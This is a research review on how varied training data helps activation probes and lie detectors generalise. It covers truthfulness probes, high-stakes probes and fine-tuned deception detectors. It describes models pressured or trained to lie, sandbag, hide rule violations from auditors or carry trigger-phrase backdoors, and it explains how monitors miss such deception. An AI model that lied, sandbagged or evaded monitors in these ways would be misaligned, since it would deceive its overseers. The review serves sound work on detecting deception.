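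Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse set of training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters far more than the captions. But they compared one collection with another and did not vary the number of kinds of images within a collection, so the benefit could come from some other difference between ImageNet and YFCC. The measure they used, effective robustness, also understates the value of more data. More data usually raises accuracy on the original and altered tests together, and effective robustness subtracts that shared gain. The gain would still be useful to a developer who wants a detector to catch more lies of a new kind.

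The same research group soon reported more mixed results in *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). They trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images, with 5 to 15 million images from each. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, for instance, while Reddit images gave the most robustness to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The researchers then mixed 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection taken from web pages, to keep the total at 15 million. The mixture's robustness fell between that of the two sources. Using all 30 million images gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

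Nguyen and colleagues offer a simple model of this dilution. If source 1 teaches a linear classifier the direction θ₁ and source 2 teaches it θ₂, then training on n₁ and n₂ examples of them teaches it

(n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂) / (n₁ + n₂),

and they prove that the robustness of the result lies between those of the two sources. The effective-sample-size formula misses this effect because it treats every kind as an equally good guide to θ. When sources differ in quality, a developer loses something by giving space to a poor one, and Nguyen and colleagues advise taking more examples from the better sources instead of sampling from everything available. For a detector this advice is hard to follow, because the best source depends on the test and the developer doesn't know which new kind of deception or attack will come next. Under that uncertainty a mixture has the merit of avoiding the worst result.

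A later paper, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025), varied breadth more directly by training CLIP models on datasets of comparable size that contained different styles of image. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of sketches. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the objects in the test reached 44.3%, so the other styles alone produced about 43% of that improvement. The results were consistent for base datasets of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images.

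The gain depended on which styles they added, and some slightly lowered the score. Doodles, which look very different from the other styles, hardly benefited. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles when its training data included doodles of the same objects, but 1.7% when it had seen those objects only in other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles largely separately from other images and used fewer of the same internal features for both. This fits the view that breadth helps mainly where the kinds of data used in training overlap with the new kind.

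Kempf and colleagues also found that adding a new kind of data can make a model worse if the training set contains only part of it. When they added sketches of some of the objects that the model had to choose between, its score on sketches of the other objects fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to assume that any sketch showed one of the objects it had seen sketched. When they used sketches of unrelated objects instead, the score rose to 36.9%. A similar problem could affect a detector trained on datasets that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, as 11 of Fomin's 17 are.

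## Truthfulness probes trained on forty datasets

In 2024, Liu and colleagues made the first direct comparison of training data breadth and volume in activation probes. They used truthfulness probes, which score whether a statement or answer is correct. They ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta model from 2023 that is now well out of date. Later papers on truth probes still cite the result as evidence that varied training data helps.

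Researchers at the time often trained such probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues found that a logistic-regression probe trained this way was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the same model whether each answer was correct was 63.3% accurate on those eight.

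### Building the datasets

The 49 datasets cover 17 tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, sorting news articles by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each example is a question or passage followed by a right or wrong answer. To create wrong answers, the researchers picked a wrong option at random where a dataset offered several. For film reviews, they swapped "positive" and "negative". For a dataset of tables with written descriptions, they changed some table entries so that the description no longer matched. GPT-4 wrote plausible false answers for most of the other datasets, and its instructions included an example that gave curling as the false answer when the correct one was croquet.

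"Correct" is therefore a broad label. In the sentence-completion task, for instance, the right answer is just the most plausible ending to a story.

### Two probes and three tests

Both types of probe take activations from the last token of the answer. Liu and colleagues read them from the model's attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one token to another. They first trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, then kept the one or two heads that worked best for each training dataset and joined their activations into a single vector h.

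One probe is a logistic regression. The other, a mean-difference probe, involves no fitting beyond taking two averages:

θ = (mean of h over correct answers) − (mean of h over wrong answers).

It judges an answer correct if θ·h is at least 0.

Eight datasets from three tasks (short trivia answers, summaries and sentence completion) served only for testing. In the cross-task test, the probes train on the 41 datasets of the other 14 tasks. The cross-domain test adds the other datasets from the test dataset's task, and the in-domain test also adds training examples from the test dataset. The table gives average accuracy on the eight datasets, in percent.

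| Detector | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | 54.4 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Mean-difference probe | 50.7 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 56.5 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 85.2 |
| Prompted detector | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |

The prompted detector's scores vary only because the worked examples in its prompt do.

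Adding a closely related dataset to the training data sometimes lowered accuracy. With one set of news summaries added, the fine-tuned detector's accuracy on the other set, XSum, fell from 78.7% to 58.2%. The mean-difference probe lost 8 points on XSum, while the logistic-regression probe gained about 2.

### More tasks or more examples

Accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose as the number of training tasks grew to 14. The number of training examples also grew, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because probes trained on all 41 datasets did about as well with 10 examples from each as with 800.

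The formula for effective sample size predicts a similar pattern. If a fifth of the variance lies between datasets (ρ = 0.2), the effective sample size is about 146 for 41 datasets of 10 examples, 204 for 41 datasets of 800, and 5 for a single dataset of 800. Liu and colleagues did not estimate ρ, so these figures are only illustrative. They explain the pattern by saying that linear probes need little data. Checkervarty's probes also needed few examples, although data needs can vary with the concept.

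Together, the two sets of results compare training sets of roughly fixed total size. Probes trained on ten examples from each of 41 datasets, or 410 examples in total, scored about 70% on the eight datasets of unseen tasks. The TruthfulQA probe, trained on up to 800 examples, scored 54.4% on the same eight.

But TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor dataset to train on. *how well do truth probes generalise*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets. Of the probes on the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. The best probe, trained only on a topic-classification dataset, recovered 92.8% on average. The scoring was more lenient, since it mostly tested whether a probe ranked the right answer to a question above a wrong one. Even so, training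 on one well-chosen dataset can evidently transfer much better than training on TruthfulQA did. Using 41 datasets may help partly because the developer no longer has to know which one to choose.

The method also needs more labels than the 10 examples per dataset. Liu and colleagues used another 100 examples from each dataset, or 4,100 in all, to choose the attention heads, and more examples from the training tasks to tune two other settings. A developer with only 410 labels could not follow the same procedure.

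A probe could also score well by recognising GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in four of the eight test datasets and in several training datasets. The training data includes long-answer versions of two of the test datasets. If style were the main explanation for the scores, the probes should do worse on the four test datasets that came with their own wrong answers, but the mean-difference probe averaged 71.5% on those and 69.4% on the four with wrong answers from GPT-4.

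### Fine-tuning the whole model

Training on more tasks helped the fine-tuned detector more than it helped the probes. Fine-tuning on one task did worse than probing on the unseen tasks, but fine-tuning on all 14 reached 77.7%, about 7 points above the better probe. Fine-tuning can change the model's internal features, so it may need varied data to avoid fitting the peculiarities of one task, and may gain more from that data. Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples per dataset only for the probes, so their finding that 10 examples are enough may not hold for a detector with billions of adjustable weights.

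Fine-tuning also seems to have made correctness easier to read from the model's activations. Liu and colleagues trained the logistic-regression probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, where it scored 75.2%, up from 69.2%.

All of these scores are far too low for a monitor. If a probe with 70% accuracy makes errors equally often on right and wrong answers, it flags 30% of the right ones, while researchers usually allow only 1%. The mean-difference probe scored higher on two other models, with 77.1% on Mistral-7b and 73.9% on Llama-2-13b-chat, but simply asking Llama-2-13b-chat gave 72.7%.

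### Later tests on newer models

Later studies use newer models but usually far fewer datasets. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the models' own answers to seven datasets of general questions, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well among the trivia datasets but poorly between most other pairs. Probes trained on six datasets still performed substantially worse on the seventh. A weighted sum of the six separate probes, even with weights fitted on the seventh dataset, performed worse than a probe trained on that dataset. A nonlinear probe did no better than a linear one.

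This counts against the idea that a handful of varied datasets is enough. It is weaker evidence about 41 datasets, because Azizian and colleagues did not measure how the drop changes as datasets are added. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they measured errors at a working threshold. On unseen tasks, their probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct and recognised 52% of correct ones. A stricter method of setting the threshold cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers recognised to 24%.

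Probes sometimes fail to transfer for reasons other than narrow training data. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes ranked negated statements ("Paris is not in Australia") almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation well. Probes still transferred poorly to harder statements. One trained on counting claims about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five, while one trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. A developer who sees poor transfer should therefore try other layers before collecting new datasets.

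The choice of labels matters too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They included statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess, which a model has no basis for calling true or false. Common true/false probes often confidently classified these statements as one or the other, and they transferred poorly between topics. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and examines every token instead of only the last. It transferred better, partly because it had trained on the third class. But it also transferred better than a simpler three-class probe that read only the last token, so the choice of tokens seems to matter as well. Each probe trained on a single topic,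 so the method improved transfer without broader training data, and the results neither confirm nor contradict the advantage of more datasets.

A more basic doubt is whether truth probes detect anything beyond the wording of a statement. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training classifiers on text instead of a model's activations. On two datasets from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that compare the sizes of numbers, the text classifier was 97 to 99% accurate, so a probe's high score on them is weak evidence that it detects truth. When Garg trained the classifier on those two datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. Transfer between such different datasets is therefore much better evidence of a truth signal than a high score on familiar data, which supports testing probes on unseen tasks, as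 Liu and colleagues did.

That signal may still be fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truthfulness representations degrade when a statement is presented in a superficially different way, across several probing methods and model families. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it tested did no better than chance on new kinds of data.

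Later studies on newer models provide good evidence for the problem Liu and colleagues started from, that a probe trained on one dataset often fails on others, but weaker evidence for their remedy. None of these studies varies the number of datasets and the number of examples per dataset separately, and the models, though newer than Llama 2, are far behind those that companies now deploy.

### False statements and lies

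Even a perfect truthfulness probe would not be a lie detector, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false and means to mislead. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date, a deception monitor should not flag the error. A model can also deceive without saying anything false, by leaving out an important fact.

Liu and colleagues label answers as correct or incorrect, and GPT-4 wrote many of the incorrect ones. The model under study did not write those answers and may not know that they are wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can differ from what the model knows, but expect the two to agree in most cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that probes trained on such labels may reflect the labeller's knowledge instead of the model's.

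Evidence is mixed on how much a probe benefits from training data specific to the model it monitors. *HACK* (2025) found that a probe trained without such data was worse at detecting the model's own false answers. But the probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also worked on text written by other models, which suggests that they mostly track general features of factual text. Such a probe could help catch errors but would not distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

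*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests the difference directly on Llama-3.3-70B. To collect lies told to please a user, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, first on their own and then with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies.

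In another test, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. Probes trained on ordinary truths did about as badly there. Training on true and false statements about varied subjects was not enough for them to work when the model's reason for speaking changed.

One probe trained on all of these types together did well on every one, so a single linear direction can cover both false statements and lies told to please a user. But its training data included examples of those lies, so the result does not show that a probe trained only on a broad collection of truths, or of other lies, would catch them. Hopkins and colleagues' negative result on new types of lies is a reason to doubt that it would.

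## When examples of one kind cover other kinds

Liu and colleagues found that truthfulness probes improved when trained on more tasks, but did about as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Other detectors may behave differently. How much a developer gains from a new kind of example depends on coverage, or how well the existing kinds already prepare the detector for it. Collecting more kinds is mostly wasted effort if one kind covers the rest, but the developer needs examples of every kind if none covers another.

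### High-stakes probes trained on synthetic text

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are an example of wide coverage. GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 8,000 training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied on telltale words, so they had it describe pairs of situations first, such as a chemical plant illegally dumping waste near a fishing town and a school composting project that students were losing interest in. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles.

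The tests used six outside datasets: chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, records of software tool use, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The synthetic training data contained only single messages and no tool use. Its examples averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804. The probe's mean AUROC on the outside datasets was still 0.916, down from more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the outside datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

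Some of the variety in the training data was unnecessary. A probe trained on messages in one language, tone, length or style was about as accurate on the others. But these are all differences in how people write, and the probe's worst failures had other causes. In the tool-use records, it missed cases where the stakes depended on who was using the system, such as a routine stock-price lookup for a firm that trades on the answer. It also flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery because the message mentioned an emergency exit. On the mental health posts, it did worse than every language-model detector. Thousands more messages from the same generator would probably not have fixed these problems.

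The result also seems to depend on details of the set-up. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on part of the same synthetic data, using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on new synthetic examples, but none of their probes exceeded 0.774 on the chatbot conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues had reached 0.95. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the gap, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe averaged 0.887 across the six datasets when they used the same 8B model. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples and excluded the formatting tokens that mark each turn of a conversation.

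### Adding a few real examples

Four of the six outside datasets had spare labelled examples, which McKenzie and colleagues used to measure how much a little data of the right kind would help. They took a probe trained on the synthetic data and trained it further on a small number of these real examples, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples, 0.4% of the size of the synthetic set, noticeably improved the probe. With more examples, it overtook the best prompted detector, which used the whole of Llama-3.3-70B.

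Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both synthetic and real examples did better than one trained on the real examples alone, though the advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew. Mixing all the data from the start worked slightly less well than training on the synthetic data first and adding the real examples afterwards.

A developer can use this method only after seeing some of the traffic the detector will monitor. It suits a company that launches a monitor and then labels a few dozen of its own conversations. It doesn't help with the first appearance of a new attack, because there are no examples to label yet.

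### Learning curves for three concepts

McKenzie and colleagues studied only one concept, high-stakes situations, so their results can't show whether it is unusually easy to generalise about. Checkervarty compared it with two other concepts, using the same probe design and the same four language models to write the training data.

The high-stakes test sets were four that McKenzie and colleagues had used. The second concept was whether an assistant's reply could harm a person. In three of its four test sets, each prompt appears with both a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic does no better than guessing. The third concept was whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Its six test sets cover five kinds of failure: a needless refusal, an answer based on a stereotype, a contradiction of a supplied document, an exaggeration, and answering an earlier question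 again, which has two test sets. Together the fourteen test sets contain 6,462 conversations.

Each generator wrote 600 examples per concept from a general prompt, which only defined the concept, and 600 more from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these examples, with eight random draws for most sample sizes. It ran most of the experiments on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, and repeated the main ones on three smaller models.

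Some concepts needed much more data than others. With the detailed prompt, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the high-stakes probes' AUROC by 0.007 to 0.024, depending on the generator. The drop was 0.013 to 0.055 for the harmful-reply probes and 0.076 to 0.208 for the instruction probes.

To put all the results on one scale, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the scores on each test set:

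A(n) = L + (U − L) / [1 + (h/n)^s].

Here A(n) is the probe's AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and s sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size is h. When n = h, the fraction h/n is 1, so the AUROC is exactly halfway from L to U.

Suppose two probes both start at 0.5, approach 0.9 and have s = 1. The one with a half-gain size of 22 reaches 0.81 after 80 examples and 0.89 after 590, while the one with a half-gain size of 164 reaches 0.63 and then 0.81. In the experiments, the median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

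The choice of concept and test set accounted for 42 to 45% of the variation in half-gain size. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. The concepts also ranked in the same order when the training examples were real conversations.

The half-gain size describes how fast a probe improves, but not how good it becomes. At 590 examples, the detailed prompt raised the AUROC of instruction probes by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators, and that of harmful-reply probes by at most 0.03. Each comparison used the same number of examples, so volume can't explain the gain. But the detailed prompt described the test sets, so the gain is better evidence for training on the right kinds of example than for training on many kinds. With the general prompt, adding examples could even make a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B was the generator,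 the AUROC of the instruction probes fell from 0.778 at 80 examples to 0.712 at 590.

### Training with and without a test set's own kind

Instruction following had six test sets and the other concepts had four, so it might need more data simply because it has more kinds of examples. To test this, Checkervarty labelled each training example by kind, according to the test set it resembled or came from. For each test set, Checkervarty then trained probes on three collections: examples of that set's kind, the full mixture of kinds, and the mixture without that kind.

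The statistic R is the half-gain size of the mixture divided by the half-gain size of the test set's own kind. R is about 1 if examples of every kind are equally useful. It is about K if only examples of the test set's own kind help, because they make up one in K of the mixture.

The second statistic, G, is the share of the mixture's improvement that remains when the test set's own kind is left out of training. If the full mixture raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9 and the reduced one raises it to 0.7, G is 0.5. The third, T, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A developer can calculate T from the training data without knowing what traffic the detector will monitor.

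The table gives the median for each concept. R is a median of ratios, so it might not equal the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.

| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
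| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The half-gain size of a single kind is similar across concepts, but how much the other kinds contribute varies widely. A high-stakes probe trained without a particular kind of conversation still achieves 95% of the improvement that the full mixture provides. An instruction probe trained on real examples achieves only about half of the improvement when one kind is left out.

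On generated data, the instruction mixture needed about ten times as many examples as the mixtures for the other two concepts, but a single kind of instruction example needed only about 1.6 times as many. On a logarithmic scale, poor coverage therefore accounts for 79% of the difference between instruction following and the other concepts, compared with 66% on real data.

The real-data figures also show how far examples of one kind can replace examples of another. The instruction mixture had a half-gain size of 75, or about 12 examples from each of six kinds, not far below the 17 that a kind needs by itself. For high-stakes situations, the half-gain size was 16, or 4 examples from each of four kinds, compared with 12 for a kind by itself.

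The number of examples still mattered where coverage was poor. Probes trained on real instruction examples had a mean AUROC of 0.789 with 80 examples and 0.969 with 300. Both sets contained the same six kinds, so the gain came from having about 50 examples of each instead of 13. Liu and colleagues' probes did not need as many examples, perhaps because many of their 41 datasets overlapped.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise answers in which the model contradicted its own earlier beliefs under pressure. With only 1 to 10 dishonest examples, increasing the number of honest ones to 340 raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 over a balanced training set. With 50 to 150 dishonest examples, the benefit was only 0.007. A developer with very few dishonest examples can therefore partly make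 up for the shortage with plentiful honest ones, at least for tests of the same kind.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on a few real ones. Doubling the number of emails this way helped about as much as doubling it with real emails. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. So although each kind needs only a modest number of examples, those examples have to vary.

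The probed model's internal geometry did not explain which kinds covered each other. For each kind, Checkervarty calculated the direction from the average activations of one class to those of the other. These directions were nearly at right angles to one another for all three concepts. Yet a direction from one kind classified the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95 for high stakes and 0.82 for instruction following. Directions that are nearly at right angles can still share a small component, and in a space with thousands of dimensions that may be enough to classify new examples.

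### Estimating the need from transfer

Because T needs only training data, a developer could use it to plan how much to collect. Checkervarty proposes drawing a straight line between the two extremes. If T = 1, kinds are interchangeable and R should be 1. If T = 0.5, training on one kind is no better than guessing on the others and R should be K. The line between these points is

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

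For instruction following on real data, K = 6 and T = 0.59, so

R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1,

and the measured value was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.87, so

R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.13 = 1.8,

and the measured value was 1.5. Multiplying by the half-gain size of a single kind gives an estimate for the whole mixture. That is about 87 examples for instruction following and 21 for high-stakes situations, compared with measured medians of 75 and 16.

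The rule is less accurate for individual test sets. Its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 test sets on real data and 8 of 13 on generated data. This standard is lenient because R usually lies between 1 and K. Always guessing 2 for a concept with four kinds and 3 for a concept with six would be within a factor of two on 11 of the 14 and 7 of the 13. T puts the three concepts in the right order, but among the test sets for instruction following it had almost no correlation with the amount of data needed.

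The rule fits worst on conversations in which the assistant answers an earlier question again. On generated data T was 0.79, which gives an R of 3.1, but the measured value was 32. As long as T is at least 0.5, the rule can't give a value above K, here 6. An R of 32 means the other kinds did more than take up space in the training set. The probe seems to have learned something from them that it then had to unlearn. On real conversations the error was smaller and the rule overestimated R, giving 5.4 when the measured value was 3.0.

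Generated data can also make coverage look better than it is. For instruction following, T was 0.80 on generated examples and 0.59 on real ones, perhaps because a language model's examples of different kinds have more in common than real conversations do. A developer with only generated data would estimate an R of 3.0, when the median across the test sets was 6.3, and would collect about half the data needed for the mixture.

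### Whether the results extend to deception

Checkervarty's ordering is based on only three concepts, none of which is deception. The harmful-reply concept is the closest to misuse detection, but it concerns what the assistant wrote, not what the user was trying to do. High-stakes situations are a poor proxy for deception. McKenzie and colleagues compared the stakes of a conversation with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B behaved in it. Deception increased with the stakes in two sets of scenarios and was unrelated to them in two others. In a fifth set, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, it was less deceptive when the stakes were higher.

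Instruction following may be a better guide. Checkervarty likens it to behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form, and deception fits that description well. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on the conversation it appears in, just as whether a reply follows instructions depends on what the instructions were.

Results for deception probes allow a rough estimate. The roleplay-trained probe of Yoo and Skapars had an average AUROC of 0.73 on three other kinds of deception. Treating roleplay and the other three as four kinds gives

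R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.27 = 2.6,

close to the value for harmful replies on real data. This is only a guess, since it comes from a single training kind and a single small model. The fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues transferred about as well, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 on new types of lie.

Coverage can also vary widely within deception. Bajwa and Poesio reused the instruction-based training recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on scenarios where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are worded identically and only the system prompt differs. No probe exceeded 0.706 on roleplays in which the replies themselves differ. A single value of T for "deception" would hide this difference, so a developer would do better to look at each pair of kinds separately.

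For about a third of the learning curves that showed any improvement, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten, so the medians are much more reliable than the individual values. Checkervarty left out nearly flat curves, most of which came from instruction data that did not improve the probe. The median of 164 therefore understates how hard that concept can be to learn.

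The size of the training sets understates how much labelled data the probes needed. Checkervarty trained them on generated examples but decided when to stop by using separate real conversations from the same sources as the tests: 1,908 for high-stakes situations, 404 for instruction following and 290 for harmful replies. A developer facing an entirely new kind of behaviour would have no such set, and might need more training examples or get a worse probe.

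Nearly all the experiments used one linear probe design, but this limitation may matter less. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes more than 2,000 probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Most designs performed about equally well on new kinds of data, though linear probes sometimes did worse. A different design might therefore raise the scores somewhat, but it seems unlikely to make up for kinds missing from the training data. But design can affect how much data a probe needs. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, a probe that averaged over tokens did best with small training sets, while probes that learned which tokens to emphasise needed more data to outperform it. The half-gain size of 7 to 17 examples per kind may also be too low for fine-tuned detectors, which have far more adjustable weights than a linear probe and which Checkervarty did not test.

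## Lie detectors that miss new kinds of lie

The most direct test so far found no large gain from training a lie detector on more kinds of deception. In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues reported that fine-tuned detectors recognised the types of lie they had trained on but did much worse on other types. Training on more kinds should help a lot if, as results from small probes suggest, training on one kind does little to help a detector recognise others.

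### Collecting lies from the models themselves

Many earlier training sets consist of text that the monitored model did not write. A detector trained on such text might learn features that are absent when the model tells its own lies. Hopkins and colleagues thought this could explain why earlier detectors transferred badly, so they pressured open-weight models from eight families into lying in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples.

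The team first asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role with something to hide. If the new answer contradicted the first, it became a candidate lie. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and other task details.

In one setting, a model plays chess under a system prompt that threatens to delete its weights if its rating passes 1,200. It picks the wrong move, then defends it when the user asks whether it was the best one. In another, worked examples teach the model that the option marked with a star is correct. When the star appears on a wrong option, the model chooses it and justifies the choice with arguments about the subject matter, without mentioning the star. In other settings, the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion or plays a spokesperson who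 has to explain away a product recall. The researchers also added existing datasets of deceptive text to see whether more varied patterns would improve transfer.

### Trained and unseen types of lie

Hopkins and colleagues chose the Gemma-3 models for fine-tuning because these left room for improvement. Without fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter version recognised lies with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. The fine-tuned detectors read a transcript that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?" and answered with a single token, A for yes or B for no. The researchers trained them on half the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per fold (a group of related examples), and tested them on both halves.

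Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On the other types, AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Longer training did not close the gap. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps, which used only 400 examples.

Detectors trained on a single type of lie transferred poorly to new types, and those trained on half the types transferred no better, despite the added variety and any extra examples.

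The experiment covered only a small range of breadth, though. Half of its 12 settings is six, and if a fifth of the variance lies between kinds of lie, the formula for effective sample size caps six kinds at the equivalent of 30 independent examples. The experiment is good evidence that a handful of kinds is not enough, but much weaker evidence about whether forty would be.

Detectors did transfer between some pairs of settings. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do a task with ASCII text (plain keyboard characters) also worked well on the chess setting, where models also claimed or feigned inability. Detectors of agreement with the user worked reasonably well on other versions of the same behaviour. But training on other types of lie was almost useless for detecting sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Surface similarity predicted transfer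 better than the researchers' categories of lie, so adding a setting to the training data seems to have helped only with settings that looked like it.

The transcripts did contain enough information to identify most of the lies. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, which is one reason to consider large models as second checks. Part of its task was easy because the system prompt in the debate settings told the debating model to lie. The high score left almost no room for improvement, so the team's fine-tuning experiments with larger models were inconclusive.

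### Probes trained on one dataset

A 2026 test shows how badly a detector can do when it trains on only one kind of deception. The test used five small open models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Its three datasets, which covered roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging, were among those used for the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each model processed replies that Llama-3.3-70B had written, and a linear probe learned from one dataset at a time to separate deceptive replies from honest ones.

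On new examples from the same dataset, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on roleplay did worst when tested on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. On all five models, they usually ranked deceptive replies below honest ones. Reversing their scores would have raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to do this.

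The difference in format may be part of the problem, since the roleplay data consists of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the smallest model's activations were enough to separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, which suggests a shortcut. The figures also depend heavily on the procedure. For the same transfer from roleplay to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B, Yoo and Skapars got 0.606, compared with 0.157 in this test. Changing which tokens the probe averages over also changed the result.

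Every probe in this test was trained on only one kind of lie (K = 1). The drop from about 0.9 to 0.468 therefore measures the harm from narrow training, but doesn't show how much broader training would help. Training on two of the datasets and scoring on the third would have been a first test of breadth, though it would have compared only one kind with two.

A large dataset can be narrow in ways its developer doesn't notice. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested a sandbagging detector that read numerical summaries of text from several models. It caught 89% of the deceptive cases, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. Adding more scenarios would not have removed this shortcut if the same model had written the deceptive texts in all of them.

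### Liars' Bench and lies instilled by training

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Some lies come from models that are put under pressure by a prompt. In the "harm pressure" setting, for example, a user asks a dangerous multiple-choice question and makes the harmful purpose plain, and the model gives a wrong answer even though it can otherwise answer correctly. Others come from models trained to lie. One such model behaves as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it when asked. Another does badly on reading questions whenever the prompt contains one of a group of related phrases.

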